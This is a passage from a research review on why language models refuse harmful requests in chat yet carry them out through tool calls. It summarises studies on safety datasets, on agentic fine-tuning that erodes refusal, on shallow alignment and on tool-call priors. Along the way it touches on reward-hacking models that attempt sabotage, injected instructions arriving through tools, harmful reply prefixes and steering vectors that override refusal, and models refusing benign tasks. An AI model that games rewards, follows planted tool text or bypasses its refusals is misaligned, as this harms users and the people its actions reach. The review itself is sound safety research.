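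This result suggests that even unused schemas in safety training can help. But the researchers changed the tools and the system prompts together, so either could be responsible. The size of the effect is also unclear, because the post's introduction says the change "substantially reduced" misconduct, while its results section calls the improvement "small but significant". The more modest description is safer because it accompanies the comparison itself.

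*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (November 2025), another Anthropic paper, describes a model that learned during training to pass programming tasks by cheating and then began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting sabotage. Safety training with chat-like prompts then produced good behavior on chat-like tests, but the misbehavior persisted on agentic tasks. The chat training had to undo habits the model had acquired while writing code, so it may carry over to agentic tasks better in a model without those habits.

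### Training on harmful tasks with tools

If missing examples cause the refusal gap, adding harmful requests that involve tools to safety training should close most of it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a dataset for this purpose in *AgentAlign*. They started with 240 behavior chains, each a sequence of up to five abstract operations that someone might use to cause harm, such as searching the web and then managing files. They wrote several simulated tools for each operation, then had a language model write requests that those tools could carry out.

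The same chains also produced benign requests. For example, a chain that searches the web, saves a file and sends an email could help someone find a stranger's home address and send a threat, or look up train times and email them to a colleague. Both requests use the same operations, so the model can't decide which to refuse from the tools alone. The researchers also included borderline requests, such as legitimate security testing and medical research, to discourage the model from refusing requests just because they sound sensitive.

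Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote refusals for the harmful requests, while Mistral Large worked through the benign ones step by step in a simulated environment. The researchers discarded wrong responses, such as refusals of benign requests. The final set contained 18,749 examples, including 4,010 from two public tool-use datasets.

They fine-tuned three small models on this data and tested them on AgentHarm's 176 harmful and 176 benign tasks. The table gives percentages before and after training. The task score is the model's average performance on the benign tasks, including those it refused.

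| Model | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests refused | Benign task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0.0 → 79.5 | 0.0 → 2.8 | 69.1 → 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.6 → 85.8 | 0.0 → 5.7 | 53.4 → 64.2 |
| Functionary-Small-v3.2 | 52.8 → 88.6 | 0.6 → 12.5 | 45.9 → 53.5 |

The models became more selective in what they refused, not just more reluctant to act. The difference between their refusal rates on harmful and benign requests rose from zero to about 77 points in Ministral, from 22 to 80 in Qwen, and from 52 to 76 in Functionary. Ministral's score on benign tasks fell by almost 6 points, while the other two models' scores improved, probably because the dataset also contained many worked examples of successful tool use.

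Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the data and retrained Qwen. Removing the harmful requests eliminated most of the model's new refusals, so practice with tools hadn't made it safer. Removing the benign requests generated from the chains lowered its benign score from 64.2 to about 35 and made it refuse more harmless tasks. The model apparently needed examples of both refusing and acting to learn when to do each.

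A written instruction to refuse harmful requests was a poor substitute for this training. Before fine-tuning, it raised the refusal rate from zero to 0.6 percent in Ministral and from 21.6 to 44.3 percent in Qwen. When the researchers added it after fine-tuning, the rate reached 88.6 percent in Ministral and 97.2 percent in Qwen, but the models also refused 18.2 and 29.0 percent of benign tasks, respectively. The instruction was worth adding to the fine-tuned models only if false refusals did little harm.

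These results show that small models can learn to refuse harmful work with tools with only modest drawbacks, but not why the models failed to refuse in the first place. The same training might also work by undoing damage from earlier tool training or by overcoming a habit of opening every reply with a tool call. The main experiments also didn't include a model trained on an equal number of refusals in chat, so they can't separate the benefit of agentic examples from the benefit of more safety training. This matters most for Ministral, which refused no harmful tasks at the start. Zhang and colleagues describe it as lacking safety awareness, so it may have learned to refuse for the first time rather than extended an existing tendency to refuse to tool use.

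The comparison the researchers use to motivate the dataset has a similar weakness. They report that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash refused nearly 90 percent or more of the harmful requests for information and text in AdvBench, but only 18.2 and 9.1 percent of the harmful requests in AgentHarm. The two benchmarks contain different requests, so some of the gap could come from differences in how obvious or severe the harm is.

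Other training sets vary in how much of agents' work they cover. According to *Before Retrieval Begins*, ToolSafety (2025) includes safety examples for direct, indirect and multi-step cases. Zhang and colleagues criticize an earlier dataset, ToolAlign, for focusing on requests for information and overlooking operations such as sending emails or downloading software. If they are right, safety training can include tools and still leave out the most harmful actions.

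*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that teaching agents to refuse is a category error, because the harm in an agent's action depends on whether the action exceeds the authority the user granted, and the text the model sees doesn't contain that information. On this view, refusal training teaches models to react to superficial patterns, which makes them worse at long tasks and still leaves them open to attack. The paper recommends giving an agent only the permissions it needs and enforcing those limits outside the model.

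This argument is convincing for some requests. A teacher might ask an agent to clean up a course's records, and the model can't tell from that request alone whether it may delete old grades. But a user who asks an agent to threaten a stranger has authorized the threat, and it's still harmful. Most of the tasks that reveal the refusal gap are openly harmful in this way. The AgentAlign results are also evidence against the claim that refusal training only reduces capability, since two of the three models got better at benign tasks. Limits outside the model would still be useful, because even the best of the three refused only 88.6 percent of harmful tasks.

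### Written refusals that reach the tool call

The strongest evidence against the coverage explanation is a small fine-tuning experiment in *Before Retrieval Begins*, by Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy at the National University of Singapore. They fine-tuned models on the 160 text-only examples described earlier, half of which paired harmful requests with short refusals, and then tested whether the models made fewer tool calls for other harmful requests. If refusals learned from chat don't carry over to tool use, this training should have had no effect on those calls.

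Each of the seven models had one tool, which fetched the text of a web page. In the harmful condition, the user supplied a web address and asked the model to use the page for one of 296 harmful purposes. In the benign condition, the user asked for a summary of the same page. The table gives the percentage of requests for which each model called the tool, before and after the text-only training.

| Model | Harmful requests | Benign requests |
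|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9 → 28.4 | 100.0 → 95.9 |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5 → 29.7 | 99.7 → 94.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3 → 50.7 | 100.0 → 99.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2 → 28.0 | 100.0 → 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6 → 99.0 | 99.3 → 100.0 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3 → 0.0 | 100.0 → 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8 → 0.0 | 95.3 → 0.0 |

In the first three models, tool calls fell by 61.5, 54.8 and 19.6 points on harmful requests and by at most 5 points on benign ones, so learning to refuse in text alone also made these models less likely to call a tool for harmful requests. The result is less clear for Llama-3.2-3B, whose calls fell by 36 points on harmful requests and 19 on benign ones. Part of its drop on harmful requests came from using the tool less in general, though probably not all of it.

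The other three runs provide little evidence about refusal because the training damaged the models' tool use. Qwen began repeating tool-call tokens, and Granite and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool. Those two may have learned always to write a reply, because all 160 training examples end in one. The researchers used the same settings for every model and trained each only once, so gentler settings might have preserved tool use.

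Fetching a page is also a mild action, since it changes nothing in the outside world and any harm comes later, in what the model writes. Training on written refusals might do less to prevent a call that is itself harmful, such as one that moves money or sends a threat. The researchers also didn't train a comparison group on refusals that included tools, so tool-specific examples might have worked even better. Even in the three successful runs, the models still fetched pages for 28 to 51 percent of the harmful requests.

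Despite these limits, the experiment rules out the simplest version of the coverage explanation, that refusal learned in chat doesn't carry over to tool calls. Llama-3.1-8B refused nearly all harmful requests in chat when Rodríguez and colleagues tested it, yet before the extra training, it fetched pages for 70 percent of the harmful requests in this experiment. The tasks differ, but it's still odd that whatever refusals the model had learned from its developer didn't prevent more of these calls, when training on 80 more refusals could prevent over a quarter of them.

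### Format, variety or reasons

Several things could have been missing from chat-based safety training, and the evidence for each comes from different kinds of test.

Safety training doesn't seem to need examples of tool use to make models act more safely. Training on advice given in chat improved Claude's conduct as an agent, and training on text-only refusals reduced harmful tool calls in at least three models. Including tools in the training data may still help. The AgentAlign models, which were trained on requests with tools, refused most harmful tasks, and Anthropic saw some benefit from adding tool schemas that the model never used. But neither study compared the same refusals with and without tools.

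Some evidence also supports training on varied examples. Wei and colleagues tested Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model that had apparently been trained against harmful role-play, and every role-play attack on it failed. But it also refused a harmless request presented in the same way, and it remained vulnerable to other kinds of attack. Years later, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved in a similarly narrow way after training on scenarios that resembled its tests. Varied examples should make it harder for a model to tie good behavior to one kind of prompt. Anthropic's unused tools may have helped by adding variety, but the experiment can't separate this effect from a benefit specific to tools.

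The evidence that training on reasons helps comes mainly from Anthropic's results, where better-reasoned answers accounted for most of the improvement with both agentic and chat data. These results may not extend to refusal. In the blackmail tests, the model has to notice an ethical problem that nobody has pointed out and weigh it against a goal it has been given. An openly harmful request doesn't require this, and in the Singapore experiment, eight stock refusals with little room for reasoning were enough to reduce harmful calls. Reasons may matter more for borderline requests, or when a model encounters an apparent justification for doing harm.

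An experiment could separate these possibilities by training copies of one model on equal numbers of refusals to the same harmful requests. The requests would appear in chat for some copies and with tool schemas for others. Within each group, some copies would be trained on brief refusals and others on well-reasoned ones. The researchers would then test every copy on new requests in both settings, including requests for actions with real consequences. *Before Retrieval Begins* proposes a related comparison of training on written refusals, on the decision to call a tool, and on both, with equal amounts of data.

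The most plausible reading for now is that refusal learned in chat carries over partly to tool use, by amounts that vary widely between models. Gaps in safety training probably contribute to the refusal gap, but the lack of tool calls in the training data isn't a sufficient explanation by itself. The order of training may also matter. In the Singapore experiment, the models learned the new refusals after their developers had taught them to use tools. If a developer taught refusal first, later training in tool use might weaken it.

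## Training for tool use that erodes refusal

Models learn to work as agents mostly from harmless tasks. A training example might ask for a flight booking or a bug fix, and the model succeeds by making the right tool calls. None of these examples requires a refusal. Even if a model's earlier refusals carried over to tool use, thousands of such examples could teach it to act when a prompt includes tools.

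Testing a model before and after agentic training can distinguish this explanation from a gap in the original safety data. If the gap is the cause, a model that can write the call should already comply with the grade request before agentic training, not only afterwards.

A complete test would also measure refusal in chat. If training lowers refusal from 90 to 50 percent with tools but only from 95 to 92 percent in chat, it has widened the refusal gap. If both rates fall by 40 points, the model has become less safe in general, but the gap hasn't changed.

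### Fine-tuning on harmless web and coding tasks

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) ran the tool-use half of this test in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned three open models on demonstrations of ordinary web browsing and of ordinary coding, and two closed models on the coding data alone. They then gave the web agents 63 harmful tasks on mock websites, such as buying cocaine or posting abuse. They asked the coding agents to carry out 2,085 risky operations, such as deleting the file that stores a computer's user accounts. The table gives percentages before and after fine-tuning.

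| Model and task type | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 23.8 → 61.9 | 31.7 → 7.9 |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 27.0 → 54.0 | 3.2 → 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 14.3 → 57.1 | 3.2 → 12.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 43.4 → 66.1 | 15.2 → 2.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 63.3 → 72.4 | 13.7 → 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 58.3 → 86.0 | 6.0 → 3.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 30.1 → 42.0 | 40.1 → 37.0 |
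| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.2 → 77.8 | 19.9 → 3.2 |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after fine-tuning, but fewer refusals explain only part of the increase. GLM refused two of the 63 harmful web tasks before fine-tuning and three afterwards, while Qwen went from two refusals to eight. Both still completed more of these tasks because they had become better at operating a browser. On a separate set of benign web tasks, GLM's success rate rose from 5.5 to 17.0 percent and Qwen's from 3.0 to 7.3 percent.

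Llama's web results show both effects. Its refusals fell from 20 tasks to 5, while its completed harmful tasks rose from 15 to 39. Even if every lost refusal became a completed task, at least 9 of the 24 additional completions came from tasks it had previously neither refused nor completed.

The coding results are better evidence of erosion, since refusal fell in all five models. It fell by 12 to 17 points in Llama, GLM and Gemini, which then refused almost nothing. It fell by only about 3 points each in Qwen and GPT-4o-mini, but Qwen rarely refused to begin with.

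Most of these models refused less than 20 percent of the harmful tasks even before the fine-tuning. This may be partly because of how the tests were designed. The web agents' prompt included an instruction to try not to reject the user's demands, and some of the coding tasks, such as copying a system configuration file, don't look harmful. The developers had probably also trained these models to call functions already, so the fine-tuning was one more round of tool training.

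Hahm and colleagues didn't test the same requests in chat, so their results can't show whether the gap widened. They also didn't fine-tune a comparison group on harmless data without tools. *RefusalGuard* reported that fine-tuning on such data can weaken refusal too, so the losses may come from further fine-tuning in general rather than from practice with tools.

### How an opening sentence restores refusal

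The fine-tuned models could still refuse if given the first words of a refusal. Before fine-tuning, all of Llama's refusals on the web tasks began with "I cannot", and 86 percent of those on the coding tasks began with "I can't". Afterwards, the model gave high probability to opening tokens that start an action instead. Since the first words of a reply strongly influence the rest, Hahm and colleagues tried starting the reply with "I can't" and letting the model continue.

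The web agent then refused every harmful task, but its success on benign web tasks fell from 22.4 to 10.3 percent. The coding agent's refusal rate rose only from 2.6 to 11.1 percent, and it still carried out 48.1 percent of the harmful tasks.

A full sentence worked better. The researchers had GPT-4o propose opening sentences, tested each on a handful of harmful and benign tasks, and gave the best ones back to GPT-4o to improve. The sentence they chose for the Llama web agent describes an AI committed to ethical standards that helps with constructive tasks and refuses harmful ones. Sentences of this kind raised refusal by an average of 68.3 points on web tasks and 44.6 points on coding tasks, while success on benign tasks fell by about 1.8 points.

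To find out why this works, Hahm and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations, to tell harmful chat requests from benign ones. They then applied it to the fine-tuned web agents' activations on harmful tasks. Averaged over the whole prompt, the probe's score was on the harmful side for all three models, between 3.5 and 6.1. At the last position, where the reply begins, it was on the benign side, between −4.9 and −8.2. With the opening sentence in place, the score at the last position rose to between 0.1 and 3.9.

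The researchers conclude that the models still represent the harm after fine-tuning, and that the sentence makes them use this information as they begin to reply. The probe is weak evidence for this because the sentence itself mentions harm and refusal, and the probe may be responding to those words. When the researchers pushed Llama's activations along the probe's direction, the model refused 96 percent of harmful tasks but also 98 percent of benign ones, so the direction doesn't isolate a response to harm.

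The sentence's position mattered for Llama's web agent, which refused 79.4 percent of harmful tasks when the sentence opened its reply but only 14.3 percent when a similar sentence ended the user's prompt. The researchers couldn't write the start of a reply for the closed models, so they added the sentence to the prompt instead. Refusal still rose by 36 points in GPT-4o-mini and 66 in Gemini, so the sentence must have worked as an ordinary instruction in those models.

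Llama's 79.4 percent refusal rate is also far above its 31.7 percent before fine-tuning, so the method does more than repair the damage. The result still shows that fine-tuning made the model less ready to refuse without destroying its ability to do so.

### Searching before refusing

Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, found a loss of safety that an ordinary refusal test would miss. They used reinforcement learning to train three Qwen2.5 models and a small Llama 3.2 model to answer factual questions with a search engine. The training questions were harmless, and the reward depended mainly on whether the final answer was correct. The researchers then gave 871 harmful requests to each trained model and to the instruction-tuned model it started from. A judge model scored the strength of the refusal, the safety of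 the answer and the safety of each search query, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 100.

With an ordinary prompt, average refusal scores before and after training differed by less than one point. When asked how to launder money, a trained Qwen model declined and searched for the legal consequences of money laundering instead. The trained Llama model had similar refusal scores but still wrote harmful queries in 57.1 percent of cases with web search.

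The researchers next made the models begin a search before they could refuse. The trained models then tended to make a series of harmful searches, each about a different part of the crime, while the original models more often made a safer search and stopped. According to the paper's abstract, search safety was up to 68.6 percent lower than in the original models, and the refusal and answer scores were up to 23.8 and 31.8 percent lower.

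The figure of 68.6 percent probably overstates the effect of training. The abstract presents it as a comparison with the original models, but the results section seems to compare each trained model with itself, with and without the early search, so the figure would reflect both the early search and the training. In a later test, which apparently kept the early search, the original Qwen and Llama models also scored low for search safety, at 36.1 and 27.6 out of 100.

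Yang and colleagues then looked for a direction in the residual stream that affects what the models search for. They compared average activations between harmful and benign queries from the original models, measured at the token that opens a search. Steering along the best direction raised search safety from 36.1 to 64.5 in Qwen and from 27.6 to 54.5 in Llama. The usual refusal direction changed how the models worded their refusals but not what they searched for, and in Qwen it was nearly orthogonal to the search direction. Refusing in words and choosing a safe query therefore seem to be partly separate behaviors.

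Over 200 training steps, the models' activations moved towards the harmful end of the search direction, until the projection was about 2.5 times that of the original models. The direction already existed in the original models, so training appears to have strengthened an existing tendency. Yang and colleagues suggest that the reward encouraged the models to copy requests, including harmful ones, into the search box because a query that closely repeats the question is a good way to find an answer. The paper defines the direction as harmful minus benign but reports that adding it made searches safer. This inconsistency may be a sign error.

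The team also used the direction to prevent the loss. Each time the model began a search during training, a frozen copy of the original model processed the text up to that point, and the researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda \max\left(0,\ \hat{h}^{\top}\hat{d}\right).$$

Here $\hat{h}$ is the frozen model's normalized activation at the token that opens the search, $\hat{d}$ is the harmful search direction, and $\lambda$ scales the penalty. The penalty applies only when the activation points towards the harmful end of that direction. This happened for about 10 percent of harmless training queries in Qwen and 14 percent in Llama, often enough for the method to work without harmful training examples. Search safety returned to the level of the original models, with little loss of accuracy on factual questions.

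Yang and colleagues tried a random direction as a control, which didn't help. The activations never pointed towards the positive end of that direction, so the penalty was always zero and the control was equivalent to training without one. It therefore can't show that the search direction works better than another direction that would have changed the reward. The researchers also trained each configuration only once, though the drop in search safety appeared in both model families and with both reinforcement learning methods they tried.

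### Models sold as agents

If tool training makes models quicker to act on whatever a tool prompt contains, it might also make them easier to mislead through their tools. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Same Payload, Different Channel*, compared five general-purpose models with five open models whose developers advertise tool use as a main aim of training. They put identical malicious instructions either in the user's message or in text that reaches the model through a tool, such as the tool's description, and counted how often the models carried them out. The experiment concerns instructions that an attacker has planted, so it doesn't directly measure refusal of a user's own request.

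When Syed and Yasaei gave models the same tools whether an instruction came from a tool or from the user, the models followed instructions from tools less often, by 11.6 points for the agentic models and 35.8 points for the general-purpose models. The results seem to support erosion only when the models in the chat condition have no tools to call. In that comparison, the agentic models followed instructions from tools 16.5 points more often than the same instructions in the chat, while the general-purpose models followed them 12.2 points less often.

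The agentic models still discounted text from tools less than the general-purpose models did, but they weren't easier to mislead through tools overall. Both groups carried out about 41 or 42 percent of the instructions that arrived through tools. The agentic models' discount was smaller because they carried out fewer of the malicious instructions in the user's message, 52.5 percent compared with 77.7 percent for the general-purpose models. With tools available, then, the agentic models were more cautious about malicious text from the user, which is the opposite of what a simple version of the erosion explanation predicts.

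The comparison can't show whether tool training erodes refusal, because the two groups come from different developers and differ in much besides that training. A developer that trains a model for agentic work may also put more effort into making it safe. Separating these effects would require comparing the same model before and after tool training.

### Safety that survives later training

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, made such a comparison and found little erosion. The study used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks for a larger dose of a patient's diabetes medicine without saying how much, and a careless agent guesses the dose and changes the record. Each run gets separate scores for safety and helpfulness.

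Plaut had planned to start with safe models and watch their safety decline, but all 19 open-weight models in the study scored poorly on safety from the start, usually because they acted at the first opportunity. He therefore trained four of them for safety himself, using preference pairs drawn from runs on half of the tasks, and then trained them for helpfulness. He measured how much of the gain survived as

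$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}},$$

where $S$ is the safety score on tasks left out of the training. A value of 0 means that helpfulness training erased the gain, and 1 means that it had no effect on safety. The average was 0.84, with values from 0.64 to 1.05 across models and settings. In the reverse order, safety training erased nearly all the gains in helpfulness.

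As Plaut points out, this result doesn't contradict the findings of erosion, because most of these requests don't call for refusal. A model can handle them safely by checking a record or asking the user a question. He also hasn't ruled out that his helpfulness training was ineffective, which would explain why the safety gains survived it.

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) report that safety training can also protect a model during later reinforcement learning. They trained 11 chat models to please simulated users, half of whom wanted approval for bad choices or agreement with their political views. The models had no tools. The training was on-policy, meaning each model learned only from its own replies. If safety training has made harmful replies rare, the model seldom produces one for the reward to reinforce.

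In a simulated therapy setting, two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training learned to encourage harmful behavior about as much as the smallest chat models did. Chat models with 7 billion parameters showed little or no such change, and larger chat models were also safer in this setting. But in the other two settings, general advice and political questions, larger models became more harmful. In the general advice setting, this pattern disappeared when the researchers described the chatbot as a therapist. The protection therefore depended on the situation and came from more than model size.

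Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that training on replies from other sources would bypass this protection, although they used only on-policy training. The idea fits Hahm and colleagues' experiment, where models lost refusals after imitating demonstrations instead of learning from their own attempts. It fits Yang and colleagues' search study less well, because their models also trained on-policy and became more willing to run harmful searches, though they kept refusing in words.

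### When refusal erodes

Whether later training erodes safety seems to depend partly on what it rewards. In the search study, copying the request into the query helped the model find answers, but it also turns a harmful request into a harmful search. The web and coding demonstrations also repeatedly presented tasks that the model should simply carry out. In Plaut's training data, helpfulness and safety scores were almost uncorrelated, so choosing the more helpful run didn't usually mean choosing the riskier one.

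How a model first learned safety may also affect whether later training erodes it. Plaut's models had just learned caution from tasks with tools, and their later training used the same kind of tasks. The models in the two studies that found erosion relied on their developers' safety training, which may have consisted largely of chats. If so, their refusals may have carried over only weakly to tools, which could have made those refusals easier for later training to displace. Developers might prevent this by including refusals in agentic training, as the AgentAlign dataset did.

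The way researchers test for erosion also affects whether they find it. The search-trained models looked as safe as before until something made them search first, and GLM and Qwen refused so few web tasks to begin with that they had few refusals to lose. An instruction to act by calling tools, like the one that lowered refusal so much in the experiment by Rodríguez and colleagues, might expose a hidden loss as an early search did, but none of these studies tested this.

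These studies don't show how much of the refusal gap in released models comes from tool training, because they all began with models that had already finished their developers' training. A better experiment would start from a checkpoint with chat safety training but no tool training. Researchers would train one copy on harmless agentic tasks, a second on the same amount of harmless chat, and a third on agentic tasks mixed with refusals, then test all three on matched harmful requests with and without tools. The starting checkpoint might need a few examples of how to write a tool call, or its failures could be mistaken for refusals. If training reduced the first copy's refusals with tools much more than the second's, while both kept refusing in chat, tool training would account for at least part of the gap.

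## A tool-call format that skips the place where refusals begin

Hahm and colleagues restored refusals by writing the first words of the model's reply for it. A model with tools might therefore lose its refusals simply because it never writes those words.

1. Safety training teaches a model to refuse by opening its reply with stock words such as "I can't".
2. The rest of a refusal follows from those words, so most of the decision falls on the first few tokens.
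3. A tool call opens with a different token and continues with a function name and arguments. "I can't" isn't a natural continuation at any point in it.
4. If the prompt makes the call's opening token likely enough, the model calls the tool even though it registers the harm as clearly as in chat.

The last step follows from how a model picks a token. It gives every possible first token a score $z$, and the relative probability of two tokens depends only on the difference between their scores:

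$$\frac{p(\text{call})}{p(\text{refusal})} = e^{\,z_{\text{call}} - z_{\text{refusal}}}.$$

Suppose that when a user asks for the grade change, a refusal is 1,000 times as likely as a call. If the tool instructions raise $z_{\text{call}}$ by 8 and leave $z_{\text{refusal}}$ unchanged, the odds of a call rise by a factor of about 3,000. The call is then about three times as likely as the refusal, even though the model's response to the harm hasn't changed.

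### Refusals as opening words

The first two steps rest mainly on *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), in which Qi, Panda and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions to two open chat models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model began 96.7 percent with "I am unable".

The researchers then tested the base versions of these models, which had no safety training. The Llama base model gave harmful answers 68.6 percent of the time and the Gemma base model 85.4 percent. When the researchers began the reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1 and 1.0 percent. A base model has already learned from ordinary text that people who start this way don't go on to help. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than its first few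 words.

To find out whether developers' training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base version along the text of harmful answers. At each token $k$ of an answer $y$ to a request $x$, they computed

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big),$$

which is zero when the two models make the same predictions for that token and grows as they diverge. The difference was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

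They give two reasons why training might produce it. People who write example refusals don't write ones that start with half a harmful answer. And in reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful text that the reward would penalize. The chat models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50 percent as the researchers supplied more of the beginning of a harmful answer.

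A tool call could work like such a beginning, except that the model writes it itself. But these experiments used prose answers from models now several generations old, so applying the result to tool calls is an inference.

Training can make safety less shallow. Qi and colleagues made their models more resistant by training them on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that staged preference training made three models avoid unsafe text deep into a reply much more strongly than standard direct preference optimization did. On the paper's measure, the average effect at tokens 20 to 100 was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for the standard method. If developers now train models this way, starting a reply with a tool call should prevent fewer refusals.

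The model also still registers harm after it has started to comply. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers took a half-finished reply and inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. The model's activations at those tokens made harmful and benign content easy to tell apart, and increasingly so as the reply got longer. The activations at the words the model had just written gave a much weaker signal.

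In an agent's loop, the model starts a new turn after each tool result, so it gets another marker and another chance to open with "I can't". This may be why Llama-3.1-8B ended in refusal more often when Rodríguez and colleagues let it run to the end of a task than when they scored only its first reply. Refusing on the second turn doesn't prevent the harm in the grade request, because the first call has already changed the record.

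### How a model decides to open with a call

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied the choice of the first token directly in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* They mainly used Qwen3-8B with its written reasoning switched off. In this model, a tool call always begins with the same special token, so the decision whether to call a tool shows up in a single prediction.

The researchers wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb. In one pair, the prompt describes a tool for writing files, and the user asks the model to either "save" or "explore" a function in a file. They kept 500 pairs in which the model made a tool call for the first verb and answered in prose for the second, using 300 for analysis and 200 for testing. Because they selected pairs for this contrast, the sample doesn't show how often changing a verb has this effect.

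They then ran the "explore" kind of prompt but replaced the residual stream at the decision position, on entry to layer 24, with its value from the matching "save" kind. The model opened with a call on all 200 test prompts, although the text still asked for analysis. Averaging the difference between the two states over the 300 analysis pairs gave what the researchers call the tool-call vector:

$$\mu_\Delta = \frac{1}{300}\sum_{i=1}^{300}\left[h^{(24)}(x_i^{\text{act}}) - h^{(24)}(x_i^{\text{analyze}})\right].$$

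Adding the vector produced a call on every test prompt that asked for analysis, and subtracting it stopped every call on the others. Adding it raised the call token's score by 7.39 on average, which would multiply that token's odds against a token with an unchanged score by about 1,600. In a separate control, a random vector of the same length produced calls on 18.7 percent of analysis prompts, so a small part of the effect may come from the vector's length alone.

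The vector also worked outside coding, though less reliably in realistic conversations. In short requests for web searches, database queries and emails, it completely controlled whether the model called a tool. In long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools, subtracting it stopped 36.7 percent of calls, and adding it produced calls on 70.0 percent of turns where the model would otherwise have written prose. Random vectors changed at most 1.5 percent of these decisions. In six other models from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families, replacing the full state at a suitable layer recovered the call on 93.5 to 100 percent of test prompts.

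To find out why the model called tools so readily, Gong and colleagues removed parts of the tool instructions. The full instructions contain a short description of the model's role, the tool schema, and a format template for writing a call. Neutral requests used verbs such as "consider" or "handle", and analysis requests used verbs such as "discuss". The table gives the average probability that the first token opens a call.

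| Tool instructions in the prompt | Neutral request | Analysis request |
|---|---|---|
| Role, schema and format template | 0.849 | 0.004 |
| Role and format template | 0.952 | 0.411 |
| Role and format template, with unrelated text as long as the schema | 0.731 | 0.155 |
| Format template only | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Role and schema | under 0.000001 | under 0.000001 |

The format template alone creates a call prior, making a call almost certain even when the user asks for a discussion and the prompt describes no tool. Adding the schema mainly makes the model sensitive to wording, so it still tends to make calls for neutral requests but hardly ever for analysis requests. Part of that sensitivity seems to come from the schema's length, since unrelated text of the same length had some of the same effect. Without the template, the model almost never produced the special token, perhaps because nothing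 in the prompt told it to write calls that way.

The prior also depends on there being a task. Greetings, unrelated questions and empty messages produced no calls.

With the full instructions, then, a tool call is close to the default response to a task. Gong and colleagues found that verbs such as "discuss" activate features that suppress the call, while verbs such as "write" mostly leave the default in place. When they switched off the five most suppressive features, out of more than 655,000, the call rate on analysis requests rose from 3.0 to 25.5 percent. Switching off five random features from the same layers had almost no effect.

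A refusal would have to overcome the same default. The researchers note a structural resemblance to refusal, in which a compact signal also overrides a strong tendency, but all their tasks were harmless. They did not test whether a harmful request activates the features that hold back a call, some other mechanism, or nothing strong enough to prevent the call. The idea that refusal competes with the call prior is therefore an inference from two separate lines of research.

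Researchers could test this by subtracting the vector from prompts where a model makes a harmful call and reading what the model writes instead. If it refuses, the call prior had been overriding a working refusal. If it writes a helpful answer to the harmful request, refusal was too weak even without the call prior.

### Requests that fit a tool's parameters

Models also respond to how neatly a request fills in a tool's parameters, which is another reason to expect them to make calls on harmful requests. In *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave models requests, each with a single tool that couldn't serve it. In one case, a user asks whether a game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation store, but the tool checks sales of Nintendo Switch games. The request still supplies both of the tool's parameters, a title and a region.

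The researchers tested five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, three of them from the Qwen3 family. When they paired requests with tools at random, the models called the wrong tool at most 0.16 percent of the time. When the request matched the tool's parameters, the rate was 10.5 to 41.9 percent, depending on the model. Adding four more matching parameters raised the rate to as much as 90.4 percent.

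When Liu and colleagues replaced one of the tool's parameters with one that the request didn't fill, Qwen3-8B's calls fell by 58 percent. The tool was equally useless before and after the swap, so the drop is evidence that the match between request and parameters itself helps cause the calls.

The researchers identified one set of attention patterns that checks whether the tool serves the user's goal and another that matches details of the request to parameters. In Qwen3-8B, the second set relied heavily on the instruction that specifies the call format, which fits the role of the format template in Gong's experiments. Strengthening the first set and weakening the second cut Qwen3-8B's wrong calls from 30.4 to 4.3 percent on the basic test. Its score fell about 4 points on one ordinary tool-use test and rose about 4 on another, so the change didn't just make it less likely to use tools. A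 written instruction to decline when no tool fits lowered the rate of wrong calls only to 19.9 percent.

So the model had the information it needed to decline, but the matching parameters outweighed it. Something similar could happen with harmful requests. The grade request, for example, already supplies most of what the change_grade function needs. Benchmarks such as AgentHarm also supply functions that suit each harmful task, which could make models more likely to call a function in the same experiments that reveal the refusal gap.

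This remains speculative, since a useless tool and a harmful request are different reasons not to act. But if a match between request and parameters makes models less likely to refuse, then adding parameters that a harmful request happens to fill should reduce refusals further, even though the harm stays the same.

### Forcing an answer format without tools

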